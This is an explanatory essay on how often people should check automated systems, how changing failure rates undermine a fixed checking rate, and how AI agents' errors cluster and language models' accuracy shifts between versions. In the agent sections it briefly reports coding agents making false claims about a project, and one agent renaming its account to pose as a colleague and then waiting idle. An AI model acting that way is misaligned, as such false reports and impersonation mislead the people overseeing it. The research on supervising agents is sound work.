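# Changing reliability in automation and the limits of a fixed optimal checking rate

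## How is an optimal checking rate calculated, and what must stay constant?

People supervise many automated systems mainly by checking them from time to time. Pilots scan the instruments while an autopilot flies the aircraft, and an operator watches the panels while an automatic controller holds a chemical plant at its set temperatures. Engineers call this supervisory control, and since the 1950s they and the psychologists who work with them have tried to calculate how often the person should check. The calculation gives a single answer only if the system's statistical behavior stays as it was when measured. Real systems wear out, change their operating conditions and receive new software, so a checking rate that was right last year may no longer be right.

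An operator runs an automatic pump that occasionally sticks without setting off an alarm. To find out whether it has stuck, she has to walk over and look, which takes her away from other work. Her checking rate is how often she inspects the pump, and the checking interval is the time between inspections, so two checks an hour means an interval of 30 minutes. The pump's failure rate is the expected number of new faults per unit of time. A rate of 0.01 per hour means one fault every 100 hours on average. Some systems produce separate outputs instead of running continuously, such as a program that reads handwritten postcodes. For these, the useful measure is the error rate, the share of outputs that are wrong. Reliability is one minus the error rate, so a program that misreads 3 postcodes in 100 has an error rate of 3% and a reliability of 97%.

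The psychologist Neville Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, described the normal phase of supervision as essentially a search. The supervisor knows where each variable should be and how far it may stray, and scans the displays for any that has strayed too far. She doesn't need to act until something abnormal happens. Nearly every check therefore finds nothing, and she gets very little feedback on whether she is checking too often or too seldom, which is a good reason to calculate the rate.

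### Reading a moving dial

The best-known early answer came from communication engineering. Claude Shannon had shown that a signal with no frequencies above W cycles per second can be redrawn completely from readings spaced 1/(2W) seconds apart. The psychologist John Senders applied this to people watching instruments, proposing that an observer needs about 2W looks per second to track a dial with bandwidth W (its highest frequency). A pointer with a bandwidth of 0.1 Hz therefore needs 0.2 looks per second, or one every five seconds. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, explain the rule with a sine wave, which takes at least two points per cycle to redraw. They add that an observer who can also see how fast the pointer is moving needs only W looks per second, or one every ten seconds in this example.

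Senders wanted to use the rule to design instrument panels. For each dial, he multiplied the number of looks needed by the time each look takes, then added the results and compared the total with the time available. In his 1964 experiment, five students watched four dials with bandwidths of 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.64 Hz. Under the rule, the dials need a total of 2.4 looks per second, which leaves about 0.4 seconds for each look, including eye movement.

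The students came close to this rule. Their glance rate rose linearly with bandwidth, with a slope of 2.44 against a predicted 2. In later experiments with six dials, the relationship was just as linear, but the slope fell to 0.61. By that fitted line, people looked at a 0.48 Hz dial about 0.47 times a second, half the rate given by the rule, and at a 0.03 Hz dial about 0.2 times a second, more than three times the rate given by the rule. One explanation that Eisma and colleagues report is that people go back to a slow dial because they have forgotten its reading.

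A more basic problem, which Senders himself conceded, is that most real observers have no interest in redrawing the signal. *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966), a report for NASA, describes them as "check-reading", which means they only want to know whether the value is within limits. The students in the earlier experiment were check-reading too. According to the report, their glances were proportional to bandwidth only because all four signals had the same power and the same limits. A check-reader should look when the probability that the value is out of limits passes a threshold, which depends on the loss from looking and the loss from an out-of-limits value.

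### The cost of looking and the cost of not looking

The simplest version of that trade-off needs three numbers. Each check costs c. Faults arise at a rate of λ per hour, and each one costs d per hour until a check finds it.

If the operator checks every T hours, she makes 1/T checks per hour and pays c/T for them. A fault is equally likely to begin at any moment between two checks, so on average it lasts T/2 hours before the next check and costs dT/2. With λ faults per hour, the total cost per hour is

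C(T) = c/T + λdT/2.

Longer intervals shrink the part of the cost that comes from checking and swell the part that comes from faults. The minimum lies where the derivative, −c/T² + λd/2, equals zero, which gives

T = √(2c/(λd)).

At this interval the two parts are equal, and the total comes to √(2cλd) per hour.

For the pump, let one check be the unit of loss, so c = 1. Suppose an hour of unnoticed sticking is as bad as 200 checks, so d = 200, and let λ = 0.01 per hour. Then λd = 2, the best interval is √(2/2) = 1 hour, and the total loss is 2 per hour, with 1 from checking and 1 from faults. Checking every half hour raises the total to 2.5 per hour, with 2 from checking and 0.5 from faults. Checking every two hours also gives 2.5, with 0.5 from checking and 2 from faults, so the operator does worse by checking either too often or too rarely.

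Because the formula takes a square root, the best interval changes proportionally less than its inputs. If faults become a hundred times rarer, the best interval becomes only ten times longer.

### What has to hold still

The formula is short because it leaves out many factors, only some of which matter a lot.

- The failure rate λ is constant. It's the same on Monday as on Friday, and the same in the first hour after a restart as in the hundredth.
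- The costs c and d are constant too. A check costs no more in a busy hour than in a quiet one, and the tenth hour of an unnoticed fault does no more damage than the first. For a leak that slowly floods a basement this is plainly false.
- Faults are independent, so finding one gives no information about when the next will come. If faults arrive in clusters with the same long-run average, an operator on a fixed interval still pays the cost that the formula gives. But she could do better by looking again soon after each find, so the fixed interval is no longer the best rule available.
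- Checks are perfect. Suppose instead that each check catches an existing fault with probability 0.8. Some faults then survive into the next interval or the one after, the average fault lasts 0.75T instead of 0.5T, and the best interval for the pump drops from 60 minutes to about 49.
- The product λT, the expected number of faults per interval, is well below 1. This matters when a pump that has already stuck can't stick again. At λT = 0.01, as in the example, the formula overstates the time spent in a faulty state by about 0.3%, which nobody would notice. At λT = 1 it overstates it by more than a third.

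An analyst can correct for most of these. Imperfect checks need one more parameter, and rising damage needs a different cost curve. A changing λ is harder to handle because the operator has to infer it from faults, which occur irregularly even when λ is constant.

The steadiness that the formula requires is called stationarity. A stationary process is a random process whose statistical properties do not change over time, although its values do. With λ fixed at 0.01 per hour, 1,000 hours of running bring 10 faults on average. One block of 1,000 hours may bring 7 faults and the next 13 without any change in the pump. By the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events, about 73% of such blocks have between 7 and 13 faults. If a worn seal raises λ to 0.04, the expected count rises to 40, which a pump still at the old rate would reach less than once in a trillion blocks.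 The swing from 7 to 13 does not change the best checking interval, but the worn seal cuts it to half an hour. A system's reliability is non-stationary when its underlying level changes in this way, beyond chance variation around a constant level.

The 2W rule needs W to stay constant, just as λ had to. Senders defined an instrument's bandwidth by the pattern of pointer movements it produces "under given system conditions", so it may differ under other conditions. The experiments could hardly reveal such a change, since the experimenters controlled the signals. When Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial study with 86 participants, they built every pointer's movement from a sum of sine waves and gave the six dials the same six bandwidths in all seven videos. This is sensible laboratory practice, but it means that the close fit between glances and bandwidth comes from displays whose bandwidths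 couldn't drift.

Moray recognized the gap between such tasks and industrial work in 1980. He quoted the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, who had contrasted the stable requirements of laboratory tasks with real tasks, where "operating conditions and the system itself are liable to change". Moray also defined failure detection, which he thought was perhaps the central task in supervisory control, as the detection of a permanent change in how a system behaves. By that definition, the supervisor's task is to detect breaks in stationarity. The square-root formula accounts for one kind of break, individual faults, by treating them as events that arrive at a steady rate, but it does not account for changes in that rate.

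### Letting the last reading set the next interval

Early researchers also considered checking intervals that vary. Senders and colleagues devoted much of the theory in their 1966 report to what they called conditional sampling, in which the time until the next look depends on what the observer saw at the last one. The observer should look again sooner if the pointer was close to its limit than if it was near its average.

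Elkind worked out one version in detail. The observer reads the value Y exactly but can't tell how fast it is moving. She accepts a small probability q that the signal will be beyond its limit L when she next looks. The signal varies around zero with standard deviation σ and has a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. The other ingredient is the autocorrelation ρ(τ), the correlation between the signal's value now and its value τ seconds later. Given a reading of Y, the best forecast for τ seconds ahead is ρ(τ)Y, and the uncertainty around that forecast has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ(τ)²). Just after a look, ρ is close to 1 and the forecast is tight. As time passes ρ falls towards zero, and the forecast fades into the signal's long-run average with its full spread. The next look is due at the first moment when

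ρ(τ)Y + nσ√(1 − ρ(τ)²) = L,

where n depends on the risk she accepts (n is about 2.33 for q = 1%).

Suppose the limit is two standard deviations above the average, q is 1%, and ρ falls smoothly to about 37% of its value every minute. After a reading exactly at the average, the observer can wait about 40 seconds. She can wait about 8 seconds after a reading halfway to the limit, less than 2 seconds after one three-quarters of the way there, and not at all after one at the limit.

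Grignetti, another co-author, tried a different criterion, which was to look when the probability of being over the limit peaks. This happens when ρ has fallen to Y/L. For the reading halfway to the limit, the wait is about 42 seconds instead of 8, and the risk at that moment is about 4% instead of 1%. The signal and the reading are the same in both cases, but the "optimal" wait differs by a factor of five because the two men optimised different things. Anyone who compares an operator with an optimum should therefore say which criterion defines that optimum.

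In Jaime Carbonell's queueing model, which Eisma and colleagues summarise, looking at one dial delays looking at all the others. The observer should therefore look next at the dial with the highest risk, which is the probability that it will go out of bounds multiplied by the loss if it does. That probability grows with the time since the observer last looked at the dial.

People do seem to sample conditionally. Senders couldn't test this because 1960s equipment did not record eye movements and pointer positions in sync. Eisma and colleagues could, and they found that a participant's chance of looking at a dial depended on the pointer's angle and speed at that moment, and that periodic sampling did not describe participants' behaviour.

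The interval in these models varies with each reading, but the description of the signal stays fixed. The observer has to know σ, L and above all ρ(τ) before she can compute any interval. If the process speeds up, so that its readings lose their predictive value in 15 seconds instead of a minute, the safe waits in Elkind's version shrink from 40 and 8 seconds to 10 and 2. An observer who keeps using the old ρ will still adjust her interval after every reading, but she will check too late nearly every time, because conditional sampling adapts to the signal's latest reading but not to a change in how the signal behaves.

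### Complacency needs a standard

A calculated checking rate can be used to judge an operator as well as to plan the operator's day. After an accident with an automated system, investigators often write that the crew had become complacent. Automation researchers use the word more narrowly, to mean monitoring an automated system less than a stated standard requires, so that the operator misses failures or finds them late. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) describe it as "sub-optimal monitoring of automation performance". In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey listed monitoring less often than some standard or optimal value among the core features of the various definitions. All of these definitions depend on someone being able to say how much monitoring is enough.

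Moray and the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed signal does not show complacency, because an operator who samples at the optimal rate will miss signals too. Only a comparison with the optimal rate can show that someone checked too little. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they also object that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect signals, when the fault may lie in poor system design.

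An operator who checks the pump every hour is checking at exactly the rate the formula gives, but one fault in six will still last more than 50 minutes before she finds it. An investigator who knows only that the pump was stuck for 50 minutes can't tell whether she was neglecting it.

The optimal checking rate is harder to calculate for a realistic job. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* sets out a cost model for a flight simulation in which participants handled several tasks, one of them automated. In that model, the optimal sampling strategy was the same whatever the reliability of the automation. Under the square-root formula, by contrast, the optimal interval between checks lengthens as faults become rarer. The results differ because the optimum depends on how the modeller defines the costs. If a plant requires its staff to find every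 fault within ten minutes, they must check at least every ten minutes, whatever the failure rate.

When the standard depends on the failure rate, judging whether an operator is complacent requires an accurate value of λ. If the pump's operator checks every two hours, her interval is optimal at a failure rate of 0.0025 per hour, but at 0.01 per hour she should check twice as often. If the pump ran at the lower rate all spring and moved to the higher one in June, she became complacent by this standard in June, even though her behavior stayed the same.

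## In what ways does the failure rate of an automated system change?

The pump's failure rate rose once, when a seal wore out, and stayed up. A failure rate can also vary with the weather, jump when a sensor fails or a software update arrives, rise slowly over months, or rise sharply for a few minutes after each error. These patterns differ in how λ changes next, and so in how well past failures predict future ones. A single accident often involves several of these patterns.

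### Rates that follow conditions

Air traffic controllers use software that predicts the paths of aircraft and warns when two of them may come too close. As *Data-Driven Probabilistic Methodology for Aircraft Conflict Detection Under Wind Uncertainty* (2024) explains, such a tool flags a conflict when the probability that two aircraft will lose their required separation passes a threshold. It then selects manoeuvres and adjusts the predicted paths to remove the conflict. Both steps depend on the predictions, and uncertain weather, mainly wind and thunderstorms, strongly affects their accuracy. Controllers typically keep cruising aircraft 5 nautical miles apart, but a 10-knot error in the forecast wind can put an aircraft more than 3 nautical miles from its predicted position after 20 minutes. The same software will therefore miss more conflicts, or give more false warnings, on days when the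 wind forecast is poor.

When the failure rate λ depends on operating conditions, it returns to its old value when the conditions do. An average rate does not show this dependence. Suppose the pump sticks at a rate of 0.04 per hour on cold days and 0.0025 on other days, and one day in five is cold. The average is 0.01, the rate that led to hourly checks, but no day has that rate. The square-root formula gives an interval of half an hour on cold days and two hours on other days. If the owner moves the pump to a site where three days in five are cold, the average rises to 0.025, although the rate in each kind of weather stays the same.

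### Degraded modes

Engineers often design a system to keep running after a part fails, with fewer functions or smaller safety margins. On the Airbus A330, three sets of probes measure airspeed, and the flight control computers normally use the median of the three readings and reject any reading that strays too far from the other two. If the remaining two then disagree, the computers switch from "normal law" to "alternate law", a different set of rules for turning the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. In normal law the aircraft can't stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back, but in alternate law the pilots have only a stall warning.

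Voting among three airspeed readings works well when probes fail one at a time. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals obstructed the probes of Air France flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. According to the *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, the measured speeds became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected and the controls reverted to alternate law. The aircraft later stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Such an obstruction usually clears within a minute or two, but in that time it can make a true speed of 272 knots appear as 97.

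For someone who checks whether an aircraft is within its safe limits, λ is the rate at which the aircraft strays outside them. This rate jumps to a higher value when the aircraft switches to alternate law. The rate there is also harder to estimate, because aircraft spend so little time in alternate law that even a large airline has few hours of data.

### Software updates

An update can change λ overnight in every copy of a system. On 30 October 2025 an Airbus A320 flying as JetBlue 1230 pitched nose-down without a command and briefly lost some height while the autopilot stayed engaged. Four weeks later Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The problem affected the elevator aileron computer, a flight control computer, when it ran software version L104. The trade site AeroMorning reported that earlier versions on the same hardware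 were not vulnerable.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, attributes the susceptibility to a software update. It ordered airlines to replace L104 with L103+ before the next flight, except for a few flights without passengers to reach a workshop. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, according to Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*. Despite the size of this response, the cause is uncertain. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order, describes a malfunction of the computer only as a "possible contributing factor" in the event.

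If Airbus's diagnosis is right, the update raised λ only during intense solar radiation. An airline that tested L104 during a month of low solar activity would have measured no change. The step change was therefore in how λ depends on conditions, and λ may not have changed on most flights.

An operator usually knows the date of an update, but not when a seal began to wear. She doesn't know how much the update changes the failure rate, or even whether the rate rises or falls, since developers issue many updates to fix faults. The failures she counted under the old version may no longer give a good estimate of λ under the new one.

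### Drift

On 25 February 1991 a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud, which struck a barracks and killed 28 Americans. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, traces the failure to a tracking calculation that became less accurate the longer the system ran. The battery had been running continuously for more than 100 hours.

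The software lost a little precision when it converted the time on its clock. Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* gives the error as 0.0275 seconds after eight hours and 0.3433 seconds after 100, growing in proportion to running time. A missile travelling at 1.5 kilometres per second covers more than 500 metres in 0.34 seconds. The radar searched for its target within a limited region called the range gate, and GAO explains that the timing error shifted this region away from the target. Two weeks before the attack, the office in charge of the Patriot had received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after eight hours. At that rate the shift would reach 50% after 20 hours, and a target that should be at the center of the gate would be at its edge.

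Although the timing error grew steadily, λ did not increase at a steady rate. For the first several hours the gate was off-center but still contained the target, so a tracking test might have shown no fault. After about a day, by the same arithmetic, the battery would miss almost every time. Restarting the system reset the clock, and therefore the error, to zero.

Mechanical wear can raise λ more evenly. If the pump's λ rises linearly from 0.01 to 0.04 over 3,000 hours, the best checking interval falls from 60 minutes to 38 at the halfway point and 30 at the end. Replacing the seal returns the interval to 60 minutes.

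### When one error makes the next more likely

Faults can also change λ. A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own. If it misreads a failing test, for example, it may edit the wrong file, and the misleading result of that edit can lead it to misdiagnose the problem again.

Statisticians often describe such sequences with a self-exciting process, which Alan Hawkes introduced in 1971. The rate starts from a baseline μ. Each incident adds an amount α, which then fades exponentially at a speed β:

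λ(t) = μ + Σ αe^(−β(t − tᵢ)).

The sum runs over all past incidents, and tᵢ is the time of incident i. On average, each incident directly triggers α/β further ones. If this ratio is below 1, clusters die out and the long-run average rate is μ/(1 − α/β). If it is above 1, a cluster can grow without end.

If the pump has a baseline of 0.005 faults per hour, with α = 0.25 and β = 0.5, each fault triggers half a fault on average, and the long-run rate is 0.005/0.5 = 0.01 per hour, as in the original example. But λ is 0.255 just after an isolated fault, about 0.097 two hours later, and below 0.007 after ten hours. The square-root formula, which is only approximate while λ is falling, gives a checking interval of about 12 minutes right after a fault and 85 minutes after a long period without faults.

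In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) tested whether a record of past incidents helps to predict AI agents' next errors. Their first dataset, AgentLogs, records coding agents working on five software projects. The researchers counted invalid actions and false claims about the project as incidents. At 5.3 minutes into one session, an agent tried to read a script at the wrong path, although an earlier search had located the script. Three minutes later, it reported that a setup step was missing, although the code it had inspected contained that step.

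For each project they fitted two models that used the same background information, such as the time since the session began and the kind of language model. One also used the incident history, in a version of Hawkes's formula with four fading speeds, all on a scale of a few minutes. They held back 78 of the 163 sessions to test the predictions. These 78 came from the most recent tasks and contained 52 incidents.

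The second dataset, ODCV-Bench, contains 950 runs in which agents carried out multi-step tasks with conflicting goals and constraints. Because its logs lack times for individual steps, the models predicted whether each of 9,017 decisions would include a failure, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist. Of these decisions, 270 included a failure.

Each model's score is the natural logarithm of the likelihood it gave to what happened, in units called nats. The table shows how much higher the model with incident history scored than the one without.

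| Test | Gain | 90% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLogs, timing of incidents | 10.0 nats | 3.0 to 17.6 | 1.9 to 19.3 |
| AgentLogs, timing and type | 15.3 nats | 6.1 to 25.2 | 4.6 to 27.7 |
| ODCV-Bench, failure at each decision | 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions | 1.9 to 7.0 | 1.6 to 7.7 |

These gains are modest. The gain of 10 nats over the 52 incidents makes the likelihood about 21% higher per incident. The ODCV-Bench gain of 38 nats over 270 failures makes it about 15% higher per failure.

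The AgentLogs result also depends on few cases. Of the 78 test sessions, 49 had no incident and 21 had just one, so only 23 incidents came after an earlier one. Yan and colleagues call both analyses exploratory. Their AgentLogs labels are provisional, and they had already explored other model specifications on these data before choosing the larger test set. The intervals don't account for either problem. On an earlier test set of 26 sessions and 20 incidents, the same kind of model gained only 1.9 nats for timing (95% interval −2.1 to 6.5) and 5.8 nats for timing and type together (−0.5 to 14.4). Even on the larger set, one of the five projects showed a slight loss.

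Errors can also cluster without causing one another. A hard task produces many errors, so seeing one is a reason to expect more. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this and add that changes in how busy an agent is could have the same effect. This is a concern for AgentLogs, whose sessions average about 8,800 minutes, or six days, including idle time. An agent can only make mistakes while it is working, so a short burst of work would put its errors close together in time. ODCV-Bench counts decisions instead of minutes, so idle time can't explain its result. It also has more failures and identifies them by fixed rules, so it is better evidence that failures cluster. Still, an agent that keeps calling a program missing from its computer would produce a cluster there too.

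An experiment can separate these explanations. In one cited by Yan and colleagues, Sinha and colleagues (2026) inserted wrong earlier steps into a model's context, and the model became less accurate on later steps. The effect appeared across model sizes but not in the tested versions that reason before they answer, so this source of clustering may be weaker in agents built on reasoning models.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes how one error can carry through a run. In its opening example, an agent needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. In 95 failed runs of systems with several agents, the original fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault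 and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. Evidence against the error appeared before the failure in 72% of the runs, but in most of those no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, and without successful runs for comparison, we can't use these figures to estimate how much one error raises the chance of another.

Correcting the first error in a cluster prevents some of the later ones if each error makes others more likely, but not if the errors occur because the task is hard. In both cases, the supervisor has reason to check again soon.

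### What the checker knows

Whether an operator can plan for a change in λ depends largely on what she knows about it. Suppose she can see which regime the system is in, where a regime is a period or operating condition with a roughly constant failure rate. With a thermometer, the pump's operator can check every half hour on cold days and every two hours on the others. In general she uses

T(x) = √(2c/(λ(x)d)),

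where x is the condition she observes and each condition lasts much longer than the interval between checks. Her checking rate changes with the weather, but her policy, the rule that turns what she observes into a checking interval, stays the same. The original model had a single constant λ. The larger one has a λ for each kind of weather, along with a description of how the weather varies. If the climate and the two failure rates hold steady, weather and faults together form a stationary process (setting aside the regular cycle of the seasons), and she never needs to revise the policy.

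Flight modes can work this way too, because loud warnings sound when the crew loses the autopilot. But a visible regime only helps people who recognise it. BEA's sequence of events that led to the accident includes the crew's failure to connect the loss of displayed airspeed with the appropriate procedure.

A larger stationary model can also describe clustered incidents, provided that the operator sees them as they occur. With constant μ, α and β, and α/β below 1, a Hawkes process settles into a stationary pattern even though λ jumps after every incident. The operator can compute the current λ from her log. Yan and colleagues also assume timely observation when they train a supervision policy that takes the incident history as input.

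Now suppose the operator can't see the regime but knows how it tends to switch. The pump's seal is either sound, with λ = 0.01, or worn, with λ = 0.04, and she can't inspect it. She knows from records of similar pumps how often seals wear out and how often mechanics replace them. She can therefore estimate the probability that the seal is worn and update it after each check using Bayes' rule. If the probability is 10%, finding a fault after an hour raises it to about 30%, because a worn seal is almost four times as likely to produce one. Finding no fault lowers it to 9.7%. She also makes a small adjustment for the chance that the seal wore out, or that a mechanic replaced it, during the hour.

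If the probability of a worn seal is 10%, her expected λ is 0.013 and the square-root formula gives an interval of 53 minutes. At 30%, the expected λ is 0.019 and the interval is 43 minutes. This shortcut isn't quite optimal because it ignores the information an extra check gives her about the seal. Control theorists solve the full problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which a decision-maker who can't see the true state acts on probabilities. For a pump that runs indefinitely with constant costs and switching rates, the solution is again a fixed policy, but one that sets the interval according to the probability of a worn seal.

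The operator can't include an unprecedented change in such a model, because she lacks the numbers required. Airbus learned of the weakness in L104 by analysing an incident. Before that, an airline had no estimate of how often such a regime would occur or how high λ would be within it. Adding a state called "something new" does not solve this. The best interval is 30 minutes if the new regime raises the pump's λ to 0.04 and 6 minutes if it raises λ to 1, and she can't use data from the old regimes to choose between them.

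Whether a change has a precedent can depend on what the observer knows. GAO notes that the Patriot had never defended against a Scud and that nobody expected it to run continuously for long periods. A crew who knew only this had no reason to expect the drift. Anyone who had the Israeli measurements and understood the clock error could have calculated it from the hours since the last restart, which would have made it a visible regime.

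An analyst can sometimes find a precedent by looking at a wider class of events. If 2 of a manufacturer's last 40 updates quadrupled the failure rate, she might give the next one a 5% chance of doing the same and treat the possible increase as a hidden regime. That assumes the next update will resemble the earlier ones, which the count can't establish. She could instead assume an upper limit on λ and check as often as that limit requires, but a high limit leads to many unnecessary checks, and the true rate may exceed a low one.

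## How much do the error rates of machine-learning systems change between versions and inputs?

A developer can replace a machine-learning model overnight with one that makes different mistakes, so its reliability can change even though the model doesn't wear out. Suppose a model answers 90 of every 100 questions correctly and its successor answers 93. The update may have fixed three answers and changed nothing else, or it may have fixed five and broken two. Someone who asks only the two questions it broke would see the error rate rise from 0% to 100%, even though overall accuracy improved.

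If she plans her checks from the published averages, she will also adjust them in the wrong direction. Under the square-root formula, the best checking rate is proportional to the square root of the failure rate, so if the average error rate drops from 10% to 7%, she will check about 16% less often, even though her own answers have got worse. Her error rate can also change without any update if she starts asking the old version a different kind of question.

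### Fixing some answers and breaking others

A negative flip is an answer that a system got right before an update and gets wrong after it. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that a new image classifier can get even those images wrong that the old one classified correctly with high confidence.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, borrowed an idea from software engineering, where an update is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Their compatibility score is the share of the old model's right answers that the new model also gets right:

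C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right).

In the example above, C is 88/90, or 97.8%. The negative flip rate is the remainder, 2.2%.

Researchers tested how many of a classifier's right answers survive ordinary retraining by training one classifier on 200 examples and a second on 5,000. They did this for predicting whether a convict would reoffend, whether a borrower would default and whether a hospital patient would die. The second classifier ranked cases better every time, but it kept only 40% to 76% of the first one's right answers, depending on the task and the type of model. A typical update probably keeps more, because most updates add less data than this and a classifier trained on only 200 examples is often right by luck.

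Ordinary training does nothing to prevent such losses, because it counts an error that the old model also made the same as a new one. When Bansal and colleagues added a penalty for new errors, they could make updates more compatible while giving up little accuracy, though they gave up more as they increased compatibility.

The researchers also ran a game in which paid volunteers worked with an artificial assistant that labelled objects as defective or not. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct label, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they labelled the object themselves. The assistant was right 80% of the time, so accepting every label earned nothing on average. To make money, players had to learn which objects it got wrong. Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised its accuracy to 85%. Players earned more if the update only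 removed errors, but if it also introduced new ones, they earned less than they would have with the old assistant.

Recent measurements on language models show the same kind of exchange. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared old and new versions of several open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The tests in the table are MMLU-Pro (exam questions with up to ten options), GSM8K (school maths), MATH (competition maths) and MBPP (short programs). Each cell gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, then the share of questions the old version got right that the new version got wrong.

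| Update | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | MATH | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | +2.1; 29.3% | +3.1; 2.6% | +7.5; 5.2% | +2.8; 13.5% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6; 29.1% | +4.8; 8.1% | +23.6; 20.0% | +2.2; 10.1% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +1.8; 28.3% | +12.7; 23.6% | +1.8; 55.2% | +9.4; 14.0% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | +8.2; 27.4% | +9.2; 4.2% | +19.6; 6.1% | +8.5; 11.7% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2; 24.7% | +35.6; 4.9% | +32.0; 17.7% | +15.0; 12.9% |

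On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, Qwen3 wrongly answered 365 (29%) of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly, and correctly answered about 428 that Qwen2.5 had missed. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Qwen3 wrongly answered only 31 (2.6%) of the 1,196 that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly. Using the GSM8K result to estimate how often the update introduced errors on MMLU-Pro would therefore give a rate eleven times too low.

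Random guessing probably explains part of the MMLU-Pro loss. Qwen2.5 answered about 41.5% of the questions correctly. If it could reliably answer 35% and chose at random among ten options for the rest, 6.5 points of its score came from luck. Choosing at random again would get nine in ten of those lucky answers wrong, which would account for about 14 of the 29.3 percentage points. Users still lose those right answers, but a stronger model has fewer lucky answers, so its updates may lose a smaller share.

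People usually run language models with some randomness in the choice of words, so results also vary between runs of the same version. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, put each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions to Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 ten times and counted a change between versions only if it was larger than this randomness would normally produce. Average accuracy rose from 44.9% with Qwen2.5 to 47.7% with Qwen3, but while accuracy improved on 15.3% of the questions, it fell on 12.7%. For at least half of the changed questions, the number of right answers in ten moved by nine or more.

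The losses also clustered by subject. Qwen3 got worse at law and better at physics, psychology and economics, while Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and better at the other three. A law firm that moved to Qwen3 because of its higher average would have made its own results worse. (For Llama, the paper gives two totals for the number of changed questions, 426 and 591, which don't agree, so Qwen's figures are the safer guide.)

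Cacioli also shuffled the version labels at random and found that Qwen's 254 losses were fewer than the 299 that shuffling could produce. This result doesn't show that the losses were noise, because shuffling doesn't remove the changes. If a question goes from ten right answers to none, swapping the labels turns the loss into an equally large gain. The figure of 299 is about the upper limit if a coin toss decided whether each of the 560 changed questions was a gain or a loss. The test therefore checks whether gains and losses are out of balance, and a roughly even balance is expected when many questions change but the average gain is small.

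Evaluations usually run each question once, which is a poor way to find out which results changed. For the Llama models, this method missed 42% of the changes that Cacioli counted as reliable, and a quarter of the changes it flagged weren't reliable. Sheng and Lu used single runs, so their totals are more trustworthy than any list of changes on individual questions.

On MMLU-Pro, Sheng and Lu found that checking the answers in which the new version has least confidence works well for finding the broken ones only if the user already knows which of the old answers were right. With that knowledge, a randomly chosen broken answer looks riskier than a randomly chosen kept answer 82% to 85% of the time. Without it, the figure falls to between 59% and 63%, where 50% would be no better than chance. Most users don't have that knowledge, since they wouldn't need the model if they already knew the right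 answers.

Both studies used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and switched off any reasoning mode. These models are small by 2026 standards, and the leading systems may have quite different flip rates.

### Hosted models that change under the same name

Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep the old version, but customers of a hosted model, which runs on the provider's servers, often can't and may not know that anything has changed.

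The best-known early evidence comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), in which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the paper's first draft, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so a model that couldn't recognise primes would still score 100% if it always answered "prime" and 0% if it always answered "not prime". When they added composite numbers, the June version called almost everything composite.

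Chen and colleagues then added composite numbers to the test, and the figures became 84% and 51%, which Cacioli cites. A model that always gave the same answer would score about 51% on a test that is half primes. Narayanan and Kapoor also objected to the programming result. The June version had started wrapping its code in formatting marks, which stopped the code from running as delivered, but Chen and colleagues hadn't tested whether it worked without the marks.

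The criticism is right that a change in behavior doesn't show that GPT-4 had become less capable. But this matters less to a customer whose software ran GPT-4's code directly, because the error rate that customer saw had gone up, whatever the cause.

Any such comparison also needs a baseline for ordinary variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found that outputs from the same version differed in 2.8% of cases in one measurement and 7.0% in another. The paper also describes a more recent study in which Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test. A provider can change the version behind such a name without telling anyone.

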